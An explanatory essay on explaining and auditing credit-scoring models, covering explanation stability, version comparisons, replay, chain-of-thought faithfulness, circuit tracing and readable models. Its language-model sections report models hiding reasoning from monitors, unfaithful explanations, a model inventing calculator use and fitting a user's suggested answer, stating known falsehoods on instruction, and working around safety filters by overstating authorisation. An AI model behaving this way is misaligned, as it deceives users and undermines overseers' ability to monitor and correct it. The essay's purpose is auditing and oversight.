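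A second result shows that when explanations are gradients, they change by at most the change in the parameters times a measure of how sensitive the gradients are to the parameters. For a network with one hidden layer, Meyer and colleagues showed that this sensitivity is lower when the network's units respond smoothly. The units in the lender's tiny network replace negative totals with zero, so their response has a sharp corner, which a function called softplus rounds off.

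The experiments used five-layer networks. In one, the old training set contained health data from before 2012, and the new one included later years. Retraining changed the gradients by an average of 0.295 without weight decay, 0.150 with weight decay of 0.001, and 0.003 with weight decay of 0.01. Part of this drop may occur only because weight decay makes all the gradients smaller. But on a dataset of 9,871 loan applicants, stronger weight decay also made the top five inputs more consistent. Softplus and a lower learning rate helped too, and continuing to train the old model changed its parameters less than starting again. The models compared were similarly accurate, so a lender might get some of this stability with little loss of accuracy.

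Without special care to keep explanations stable, retraining often changed them. Meyer and colleagues added a little random noise to the loan data and retrained the network with weight decay of 0.001. Kernel SHAP then gave the same top three inputs as before, with the same signs, for only 19% of the applicants they checked, and LIME for 18%. The figure was 90% for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many slightly altered copies of an applicant. Some of the instability may have come from SHAP and LIME themselves, which can give different results when rerun on an unchanged model. Even so, if a lender lists three reasons in its letters, a routine retraining could change most of the lists.

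The theory gives sufficient conditions for stability but doesn't show that they are necessary. It also covers only models with gradients, which excludes the decision-tree models that many firms prefer. Stability is desirable only up to a point. If people with low incomes really have become riskier, the explanation should change, and a model kept too close to its predecessor would be wrong.

### Comparing the old and new versions

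The obvious way to explain an update is to explain both versions and subtract. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, define the change in attribution as

Δφ(x) = φ_B(x) − φ_A(x)

where A is the old version and B the new one. For the refused applicant, subtracting the original Shapley values gives zero for every input. Hemmat and Fatemi instead used occlusion, which replaces one input at a time with a baseline value and measures how much the output changes. If the reference applicant supplies the baseline, occlusion gives low income −30 in the old model and −20 in the new one. The difference is +10 for income, +10 for debt and 0 for the new job.

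These differences reveal the update, but they add up to +20 even though the applicant's score has not changed. Hemmat and Fatemi treat such a mismatch as a warning that adding up separate effects may be unreliable. It is unreliable here because an interaction has disappeared. A lender that noticed the mismatch could then test combinations of inputs directly.

The technique separated trivial updates from substantial ones fairly well in 45 comparisons on three small datasets. In five pairs with only minor technical differences, the top ten inputs stayed the same and the mismatch was zero. However, all 45 comparisons were between models with different settings, not between a model and a version retrained on new data, which is what a supervisor would most often see.

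Hatherley suggests developing "bi-factual" explanations of why the current version treated one person differently from how an earlier version treated a similar person. For the invented lender, one could be "low income without high debt used to subtract 10 points and now subtracts 20". Like other post-hoc explanations, these would be approximations when the model is complicated, and could give users false confidence or more information than they can handle.

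Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that a comparison of explanations should also show that the update caused the difference. They write about language models, but one of their requirements, a placebo control, would suit a lender well. The lender could retrain its old model on the old data in a different order. If the explanations changed as much as they did after the real update, the lender would have no grounds for attributing the change to new repayment records. This test would require at least one extra round of training for each update, and a supervisor would still have to judge whether the new records justify the new penalties.

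### Change reports and compatible updates

A simpler remedy is to write down what changed. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, asks firms in its checklist *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* to record each update, how each version differs and how this affects the outputs. Hatherley discusses "update cards", which would describe new performance figures, training data, limitations and biases to users.

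If each row of the table represents one applicant, the lender's card would show that the average score had fallen from 42.5 to 37.5 and approvals from six to four. This should prompt a validator to ask questions, but the refused applicant wouldn't learn from it that their letter was out of date. Hatherley makes the same criticism of update cards, which describe a model's general characteristics and not how its reasoning differs. They also become impractical if the model changes every other day, and developers often neglect to revise their documentation even when updates are rare.

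A lender could make its reports more useful by testing each new version of the model on the changes recommended in past refusal letters, and listing the letters whose advice would no longer lead to approval. This takes little computation, because each recommendation needs only one score. The lender could then warn those applicants or reconsider the update. If the model changed after every repayment, the lender would have to repeat the check constantly or accept that letters could become outdated between checks.

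*ReasonX (2026)* describes software that searches for advice that is valid under two versions of a model at once. Its demonstration used two decision trees trained on halves of an income dataset, and some of the advice from the first tree was no longer fully valid for the second. For the invented lender, "remove any two of the three differences" works under both versions. This is safer advice than "raise your income", but it required more than was necessary under the old model, and the lender could identify it only after the new version existed.

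Developers can also constrain an update to agree with the model's earlier behaviour. Hatherley cites a compatibility score from Bansal and colleagues, which measures the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. A high score means fewer surprises for staff who had learned when to trust the old version, but achieving one tends to reduce the accuracy gained from the update.

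A high compatibility score also doesn't guarantee that the advice given to applicants stays true. Suppose that people with a new job and either low income or high debt have begun to default. The old model wrongly approves both groups, and the new one rightly refuses them. If every other decision is right, the new version agrees with all six of the old version's correct decisions, so its compatibility score is 100%. But the advice to the refused applicant is now false, because the approval it would have led to was one of the old version's mistakes. A rule that preserved every old decision would protect the applicant but also preserve the mistakes. A lender often can't tell which decisions were mistakes, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

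### Replaying a past decision

A supervisor cannot learn from any of these remedies what the model did on the day of the refusal. To reconstruct that, the lender needs the model version it used that day, the applicant's data as they stood at the time, the code that prepared the data, and the cut-off. To reproduce a SHAP explanation, it must also have kept the reference data, the software settings, and the random numbers used to select the sample.

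With all this, the lender can show that the applicant scored 15 and that a good income would have given them 45. A supervisor can then check whether the refusal letter was accurate when the lender sent it. Without the old version, the same test would give 35, and an accurate letter would look false.

A lender that releases a new model once a year can store the old ones cheaply, but preserving every version of a self-updating model costs more. If the model has a million parameters at four bytes each, one copy takes up 4 megabytes, and saving a copy after each of 10,000 daily updates would take 40 gigabytes a day. The lender could instead save one copy a day and keep every new record in the order it arrived, then repeat the updates up to the moment of a decision to reconstruct the model that made it. This takes far less space, but the order has to be exactly right, and keeping people's records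 for years may conflict with duties to delete them. The lender could also let the model learn continuously in the background but put a new version into use only once a month, which would leave far fewer versions to store and check.

A replay reproduces the old decision without explaining it. If nobody understood the old version of the network, the lender can rerun it exactly and still not understand it. A replay also makes it possible to compare the old version with a later one, but it does not explain why they behave differently.

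Stored versions could also help the lender keep its word. The lender could promise that for six months, anyone who makes the change recommended in their refusal letter can have their application scored by the version that produced the letter. The refused applicant would then get the loan with a score of 45. The lender would have to accept some borrowers whom its current model rates as too risky, and it could estimate the cost before making the promise.

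## Language models that explain themselves

Suppose the hypothetical lender also buys a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It reads each applicant's payslips, bank statements and correspondence, then drafts a recommendation with reasons for a credit officer to sign. For the refused applicant, the draft recommends refusal and gives as the reason that repayments on existing debts would leave too little income to cover the new loan. This explanation is easier to read than a list of Shapley values, and a careful officer might have written it. A supervisor would still have to find out whether the debt repayments affected the recommendation.

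### One token at a time

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model calculates a score for every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. The usual formula for the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

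Here zᵢ is the token's score, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Suppose a draft so far ends with "I recommend that the lender", and the only plausible next tokens are "refuse", "approve" and "refer", with scores of 3, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "refuse" 71% of the time and "approve" 26%. At 0.5, the figures are 88% and 12%.

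The same application can therefore get different recommendations, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out. The model continues the text from whichever token the software draws. If that token is "approve", the model will probably give reasons for approving, which may be just as fluent as its reasons for a different recommendation would have been. Because the model writes these reasons after the recommendation, they can't have caused it.

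*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how far repeated runs can diverge. Researchers had trained a model to have odd habits. After it answered a question about top law schools, they let it continue 50 times from the same point. In 42% of the runs it told the reader to call the emergency services after witnessing a crime, and in 56% it encouraged the reader to vote. The model was unusual, so these figures don't indicate how often a credit recommendation would flip between runs.

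A lender could set the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the token with the highest score. This makes the output almost repeatable, although tiny rounding differences between computers can still change the result when two scores are nearly equal. It also hides how close the scores were, since a model that gives "refuse" a probability of 51% would refuse every time and look certain.

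### Adding a clue

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, often appears separately from the final answer. It can influence the answer because each token depends on the text before it. But the network also does many calculations for each token that never appear in the text, so the written reasoning may leave out whatever determined the answer.

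Researchers usually call the fidelity of such reasoning its "faithfulness". The standard test starts with a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask it again with an added clue, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. They keep the cases in which the clue changed the answer, and check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it:

faithfulness = changed answers that acknowledge the clue / all answers that the clue changed

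If adding the clue changed the model's answer, an explanation that omits the clue is incomplete. Testers can establish this without knowing how the model reasons.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such clues only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a supervisor can't assume that a more detailed explanation is more faithful. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of clue on 12 models whose parameters are public, most of them newer. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a clue and once with each kind, for a total of 41,832 runs. The clues changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a clue.

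Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted faithfulness better than its size. Models acknowledged clues that invited them to agree with the user only 53.9% of the time, the second-lowest rate among the six kinds of clue. In lending, the equivalent would be an officer writing "this looks like a refusal to me" in the file.

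Young also searched the text for keywords related to the clues. They appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A related study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examined 10,506 answers influenced by a clue and found that 55.4% had an acknowledgment only in the chain of thought and 11.8% had none. Young interprets the gap as a sign that models systematically suppress what they recognise, but it may also arise because a final answer is usually much shorter and has to leave most things out. Either way, a lender that keeps only the finished memo would lose most of the acknowledgments.

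These percentages are rough. Young cites earlier work in which three ways of judging the same 10,276 answers gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a supplier that beats a rival by five points may not have the more faithful model. The rates depend even more on the kind of clue. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful clues but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If lending models behave similarly, their explanations might omit the influence of a postcode that helps to predict default but that the lender has no right to use.

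### When the model needs the written steps

A model can defer to the user's preferred answer without writing anything down. Reconciling a year of bank statements without noting intermediate results is much harder, and anyone who reads the notes can see what the model did. Written reasoning should therefore reveal more when the model needs it to do the task.

The best recent evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told its models to evade monitoring. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was harder to monitor in these tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says this is because Astra can better control its written reasoning on simpler tasks and can solve problems in fewer written steps. On complex tasks, Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation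 as calling the overall decline "substantial".

This is awkward for lenders, because many credit files are short. If a capable model can reach a recommendation on such a file without writing out the steps, its chain of thought is optional and may omit the deciding factor. As models improve, they will probably be able to do more tasks without writing out the steps.

OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests that asked the model to hide something, which a lender would not normally do. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But the lender does write the standing instructions that the model receives with every application. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to state things it knew to be false, when it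 judged the harm to be low. A supervisor should therefore ask to see the standing instructions, because an instruction such as "always give affordability as the reason" would make the stated reasons worthless.

Some researchers think faithfulness is the wrong standard. *Monitoring monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, argues that for most practical purposes the text only needs to be "monitorable", which roughly means that a reader can use it to detect particular things about the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes 13 tests of this in 24 settings. The company has released data and code for other developers to use and intends to publish results for its future reasoning models, so a bank could ask its supplier for comparable figures.

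Monitorability suits a compliance team that wants to be alerted when a model relies on something forbidden, because the model's text only has to reveal the problem. A refused applicant needs the main reasons for the decision, which the text may omit even if it often reveals misconduct.

### Tracing the steps inside

Researchers can also look for causes inside the network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this with attribution graphs, which partly trace a model's steps from a prompt (the text it is given) to one token of its output.

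The units of a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network to imitate part of the original with "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They substitute the features for the original units and add a correction wherever the imitation falls short. For the prompt in question, they then calculate how strongly each feature s drove each later feature t:

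A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the first feature's activity, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the second. If the "Texas" feature had an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature for saying "Austin", it would contribute 1. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input. Finally, the researchers delete the parts of the graph that matter least. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

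The method makes the direct effects additive, so nobody has to choose a convention for dividing these contributions, as the lender had to for the refused applicant's 45 points. It does this partly by holding fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one place in the text to another. The graph therefore shows what information moved but not why.

Lindsey and colleagues used the technique on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and the graph showed a path from Dallas through Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This result is better evidence than the graph alone, because the graph describes the imitation.

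The graph for 36 + 59 contradicts the model's own description of its method. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens.

The model's description correctly justifies the answer 95 but misstates how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add through one process and learned to describe addition through another, by imitating explanations in its training text. Unlike a loan officer who sincerely gives the wrong reason, the model may have had no private view of its reasons that it could misreport. The lender's model was presumably trained on many refusal letters too, so it could write a conventional explanation regardless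 of what had produced its recommendation.

In another case, the researchers asked for the cosine of 23423, which the model cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. When the user suggested that the final answer, five times the cosine, was 4, the model worked backwards from 4 and reported a cosine of 0.8. When the user suggested a different answer, the model changed its reported steps to match.

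These examples are hand-picked successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests on a smaller model, the imitation without corrections matched the model's next token in 50% of cases, on prompts chosen to exclude the easiest predictions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words; a credit file may contain thousands of words.

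Work in 2026 has addressed some of these gaps. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding why a model's attention goes where it does. The website Neuronpedia now offers graphs that include attention for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. *ADAG* (2026) automates the labelling of groups of features, which people used to do by hand. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds a graph for each sentence of a model's written reasoning and looks for mismatches between the two. The estimate of a quarter comes from one model and an early version of the technique, so it may not hold for newer ones.

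For now, tracing is more useful for showing that stated reasons can be false than for checking a particular refusal. It also requires access to the network's internals, which a bank that rents a model from a supplier usually lacks.

### What an examiner can establish

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Singaporean supervisor's observation that no established methods exist for explaining the outputs of generative AI, which includes language models. An examiner can still learn a good deal about the lender's drafting tool by testing each stated reason.

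The examiner can check part of the memo without access to the model. The applicant's file shows whether the repayments are as high as stated, and the lender's policy shows whether that is a ground for refusal. If both are true, the memo may justify the refusal, whatever led the model to recommend it.

To test whether the debt made a difference, the examiner can remove it from a copy of the file and run the model again. The examiner needs to run both versions several times, because the recommendation can change by chance. If the model recommends refusal in 19 of 20 runs with the debt and in 4 of 20 without it, the debt clearly matters. If the model still recommends refusal every time without the debt, the stated reason is suspect, unless something else in the file was enough for a refusal by itself.

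The examiner can also repeat the researchers' clue test on the lender's own files. Suppose the model recommends approving another applicant in 18 of 20 runs, but in only 7 of 20 when an officer's note says "this looks like a refusal to me". Chance would very rarely produce such a gap. If only 3 of the 13 refusal memos mention the note, most of them leave out something that helped decide the case. No published faithfulness score can show this about the lender's own tool.

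Repeated runs also show how stable a recommendation is, but ruling out occasional reversals takes many runs. After 20 identical recommendations, the chance of a different one on the next run could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Getting that upper limit below 1% takes about 300 identical recommendations.

Consistency doesn't make a recommendation correct, however. Anthropic traced some of Claude's hallucinations, which are confident false statements, to a fault that could recur in every run. Claude declines to answer by default, but a feature for familiar names switches this default off. When that feature responds to a name about which the model has no other information, the model produces a made-up answer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe hallucinations as the result of an unlikely draw. Repeated runs would expose errors with that cause, but could miss the kind Anthropic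 found.

Logs provide another kind of evidence. Suppose an insurer's model drafts a claims decision and writes that the repair invoice matches the photographs of the damage. If a complete log shows that the model never opened the photographs, the statement has no basis. A log would also have exposed the imaginary calculator. If the model did open the photographs, the log can't show that the model compared them properly or that they affected the decision.

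The same limit applies to a list of sources. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models gave more weight to sources that sounded methodical but hardly distinguished between valid and impossible statistics. Switching on written reasoning did not help. An examiner who sees a valuation report among the model's sources should still check the valuation.

The software around the model should write the log, because the model's summary of its actions is also generated text. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored inside the company, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A log that recorded only the model's account would make that authorisation look genuine, so the insurer needs to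 keep the user's actual instruction. To replay a decision, as the lender could with its scoring model, the insurer also needs the full prompt, the temperature and the same model version, which the supplier may have withdrawn by then.

The lender could avoid many of these problems by leaving the decision to its original scoring model and using the language model only to put the result into words. If a draft letter told the refused applicant that a good income would have been enough, staff could confirm this by running the scoring model with that change, which gives a score of 45. If the letter gave a short credit history as the reason, staff would know it was wrong, because the scoring model has no such input. Software could make both checks before the lender sent the letter.

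## Readable models and outcome tests as alternatives

The lender's staff can check a draft letter by running the scoring model, but if someone questions the model itself, the staff still have to rely on SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. The lender could rely less on these techniques by switching to a model that people can read, or by keeping an opaque one and showing that its decisions turn out well.

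### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that firms and courts should use inherently interpretable models when decisions have serious consequences. If an explanation matched a complicated model in every case, Rudin reasons, it could replace the model. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and that person can't tell. This argument applies to techniques such as LIME, which imitate a model with a simpler one. It doesn't apply to a counterfactual explanation, which claims only that one altered application would succeed and can be exactly right about that.

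Rudin also argues that complicated models cause mistakes in everyday use. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. CORELS, a program that searches for short lists of if-then rules, produced a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes and predicts about as well as COMPAS. Anyone can see that the three rules leave out the seriousness of the current charge, so a judge knows to consider it separately. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

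Rudin concedes that companies have little reason to sell readable models, since few customers would pay each time they used a model made of three short rules. This matters less for a bank that builds its own models.

### Reading an additive model

For lending, an obvious candidate is a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each input:

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M)

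Here y is the prediction, β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve fitted to the data. If the model predicts a score, g can leave it unchanged. If it predicts a probability of default p, g is usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which keeps p between 0 and 1.

A supervisor can look at a graph of each curve, and together the graphs are the model, not an approximation of it. The income curve shows how many points the model gives for any income, whoever the applicant is. A flat curve means the model ignores that input. If the income curve dips at £40,000, people who earn that much score lower than people who earn slightly less, and the supervisor can ask why. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) add a histogram of the training data to each graph, which shows where the curve is based on few people or none. Some of their curves bend sharply in ranges that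 contain no data.

Log-odds are harder to read. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds of default roughly doubles the odds, which raises a 2% risk to 4% but a 20% risk to 33%. Babic and Cohen (2023) point out in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that anyone who calls such a model interpretable is assuming quite a lot of statistical knowledge.

A plain GAM has no room for interactions. An extended version, called a GA²M, adds terms for pairs of inputs. The five numbers that describe the lender's original model make up one:

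score = 60 − 10A − 10B − 5C − 20AB

Each letter is 1 if the applicant has that difference and 0 otherwise. The lender's three-unit neural network produces the same eight scores, so the lender could replace it with this formula without changing any decisions.

Even a plain GAM would come close. The one that best fits the eight scores is 65 − 20A − 20B − 5C. Each of its scores differs from the original by exactly 5 points, but all eight decisions stay the same, so a lender that only approves or refuses would lose nothing by dropping the special penalty for low income with high debt. If the lender also used the scores to set interest rates, the change would affect every borrower.

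### How much accuracy a lender gives up

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful inputs such as loan records. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped more, because it exposed faults in the data.

Babic and Cohen report a mathematical argument that the best readable model may be worse than the best model overall, and can't be better, because readable models are a subset of all possible models. Rudin answers that when many different models predict about equally well, at least one of them is often readable. Neither argument measures how much worse the best readable model is for a given set of loans.

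Dimitriadis and colleagues compared their GA²M with about 30 other methods on 300 tabular datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at sorting cases into classes, and its results were comparable to those of XGBoost and other leading methods. It did worse without interactions between pairs of inputs, but adding groups of three did not improve it significantly in early trials. If this holds for lending, a model may need few of the interactions among three or more inputs that people find hardest to follow.

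Dimitriadis and colleagues also withheld a region of each of 22 datasets from training and then tested the models on it, which resembles a lender meeting a kind of applicant it has never had before. The GA²M's accuracy fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, its average advantage was 0.25, but two datasets accounted for more than half of that, and without them it would be about 0.10. None of the datasets concerned loan defaults.

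A lighter restriction leaves the model opaque but rules out some unreasonable behaviour. Under a monotonicity constraint on income, a higher income can never lower an applicant's score if everything else stays the same. This makes counterfactuals more informative. If an applicant would get the loan with an income of £45,000, they would also get it with any higher income, which a counterfactual can't guarantee without the constraint.

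Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much such constraints worsen predictions, using three gradient-boosting programs on five public datasets. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Koklev also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome, which is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The table gives the relative loss on each measure, averaged over the three programs.

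| Dataset | Cases in the test | Inputs constrained | Loss in AUC | Worsening of Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lending Club | 225,277 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan Credit | 9,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 3,151 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German Credit | 300 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest datasets. On the Polish company data, they hardly affected the ranking but made the predicted probabilities much worse. A bank that uses those probabilities to set prices or capital would care more about this than about AUC.

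A small average loss of accuracy can still matter to individual borrowers. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues, 2025) compared XGBoost with and without monotonicity constraints on Lending Club loans. The constraints pulled predicted risks towards the average. Predicted risk fell more for people who later defaulted than for people who repaid, which would explain the loss of accuracy. *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, by two members of the team, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, puts that loss in the second decimal place and reports that predicted risk rose for some low-risk borrowers, often younger people with higher incomes. The team nevertheless concluded that the constraints would in principle not harm people's access to credit.

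Readable models can lose much more accuracy in fraud detection. On the card transactions that Uddin and Aziz used to test SHAP, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.870 for XGBoost and 0.925 for a neural network that links transactions sharing a card or merchant. Only 27% of the transactions that logistic regression flagged were fraudulent, compared with 61% for XGBoost and 71% for the network. A bank using logistic regression would therefore bother many more honest customers. But logistic regression is one of the simplest readable models, and Uddin and Aziz did not try one with curves and pairs, which might have closed part of the gap.

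Babic and Cohen oppose a general duty to use readable models because it could reduce accuracy and hold back innovation. They propose instead a presumption that a firm should use a readable model unless it has evidence that an opaque one is more suitable. In some fields, such as criminal justice and the allocation of donor organs, they would accept a less accurate model to gain openness. Under this presumption, the invented lender would train a GA²M first and keep the neural network only if it clearly did better.

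### Readable models that are too large or keep changing

A GA²M with 30 inputs can need 465 graphs, one for each input and each pair. With the 64 inputs of the Polish data, it could need 2,080. Developers can keep only the most useful pairs, but the GA²M that did so well on the 300 datasets used every pair. Its ranking is therefore weaker evidence for additive models small enough to read than for additive models in general. Babic and Cohen describe an extreme case, a simple threshold rule that needs 10,000 facts about each applicant. No applicant could plan around such a rule, even though anyone could follow its arithmetic.

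Readability also doesn't stop a model from changing. The lender's self-updating model had only four parameters, so the lender could list exactly what each update changed. But the updates could still reverse decisions and make old refusal letters wrong.

### Relying on a model's record

Babic and Cohen don't think that a duty to explain an opaque model will help much when a readable one isn't suitable. People want an explanation to guide what they do next and to reveal the actual grounds for a decision, and in their view techniques such as LIME and SHAP often do neither. They compare these techniques to a parole judge's clerk who notices that every prisoner granted parole that morning had a high-school equivalency diploma, and who tells a prisoner who was turned down that the missing diploma was the reason. This explanation fits the morning's decisions, but the judge may never have considered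 diplomas, and a prisoner who spends a year earning one may gain nothing.

Gillian Hadfield, whose objection Babic and Cohen discuss, thinks people are owed a justification. On this view, a bank may justify a refusal with any legitimate reason that fits the case, even if that reason did not produce the refusal. Babic and Cohen reply that a reason that played no part in the decision is useless for planning. Their reply is convincing in the case of applicants who want to apply again.

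Computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek formulated in 2018 for computer simulations, is a theory of when people may rely on a model without understanding it. As Hatherley presents it, a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable computer process produced it. Its supporters look for three signs of reliability: sound design, coding and maintenance, including accuracy in tests; use of established scientific knowledge; and acceptance by the communities that use the results. If the lender's model has proved more reliable than its credit officers, the theory implies that an officer who disagrees with a score should defer to it.

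Hatherley objects that whether the model or the human is more reliable can depend on which cases we compare. Suppose that, among 1,000 past borrowers, 900 had long-held jobs and 100 had new ones. The model was right about 92% of the first group and 60% of the second, and a credit officer was right about 88% and 80%. Overall, the model was more accurate, with 888 correct judgements to the officer's 872. But the refused applicant has a new job, and the officer was more accurate for that group. The applicant also has a low income and high debt, and among borrowers who share those traits too, the model might again be more accurate. Reliabilism has no rule for choosing which comparison should count.

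### Justifying the design

A firm can also defend the decisions that people made in building the model. *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (Strandburg 2019) quotes Talia Gillis and Josh Simons, who object to the focus on technical explanations for individuals. They want institutions to justify to regulators, or other public bodies with real powers of oversight and enforcement, how they designed a model and built it into their decisions. The invented lender would have to defend its training data, its definition of default and its cut-off of 40. People made these choices for reasons that the lender can explain even if its network is opaque. An overseer also sees the whole loan book, not just the one letter that a refused applicant receives.

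Strandburg agrees that overseers should examine a model's data, inputs, target and test results, but insists that this is no substitute for examining the logic of the rule. People who can read a rule can imagine cases in which it would go wrong and fix it in advance, whereas test results cover only the cases that have already come up. A supervisor who approved every design choice of the invented lender might still not know that its model adds an extra penalty for applicants who have both low income and high debt.

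A model can also be trained to predict the wrong outcome without anyone noticing. Strandburg gives the example of a judge who wants to know whether a defendant will commit a serious crime, but the available data record arrests for any crime. A model could predict arrests very accurately and still mislead the judge. Similarly, a lender that trains its model on missed payments might penalise people who pay late but always pay in full.

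### Four kinds of outcome test

Supervisors already accept tests of a model's results as part of the evidence for it. In a back-test, the firm compares the model's predictions with what happened later. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% risk of default, about 30 should have defaulted. The firm should test on loans made after the training period, because borrowers change. Koklev, for example, trained models on Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested them on loans from 2017 and 2018.

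Benchmarking compares the model with a simpler one on the same loans. Koklev redrew each test set at random 1,000 times and scored both models on every draw to see how far chance could explain a difference. For XGBoost on the 300 German loans, the constraints could have lowered AUC by as much as 3.2% or even raised it, so the test could not show which version was better. On a dataset that small, Babic and Cohen's presumption would favour the more readable model almost automatically.

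Stability tests check whether a model keeps working when conditions change. The lender can compare the model's accuracy from year to year, retrain it on different samples of old loans to see how many decisions change, or hold back one kind of borrower, as Dimitriadis and colleagues did. The last test comes closest to answering the supervisor's question about a recession, although a real recession also changes how people with a given income and debt behave.

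Finally, the lender can compare results across groups, for example between men and women. In a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues describe a concern that machine-learning credit models could benefit some groups more than others, so a better average is not enough. Different approval rates are a reason to look further, but they may reflect real differences in risk. Different default rates among men and women with similar scores are more informative. If 3% of the men default and only 2% of the women, the model has probably overstated the women's risk relative to the men's.

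### How many loans a test needs

Telling 3% from 2% takes more loans than one might expect. Suppose the lender accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The usual formula for the number of loans in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two chances. With p₁ = 0.03 and p₂ = 0.02, n is about 3,800. The lender therefore needs some 7,600 loans, of which about 190 will default.

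The lender also has to wait for results. Suppose it makes 1,000 loans a week, half to men and half to women, and counts a default if the borrower stops paying within a year. With a locked model, it would make enough loans for the test in eight weeks, and the last results would come in a year later. If the model changes every week, each version is used for only 500 loans to each group, so the test could reliably distinguish a 2% default rate only from one of about 5.3% or more. By the time the results for one version are complete, the lender will have changed the model 52 times.

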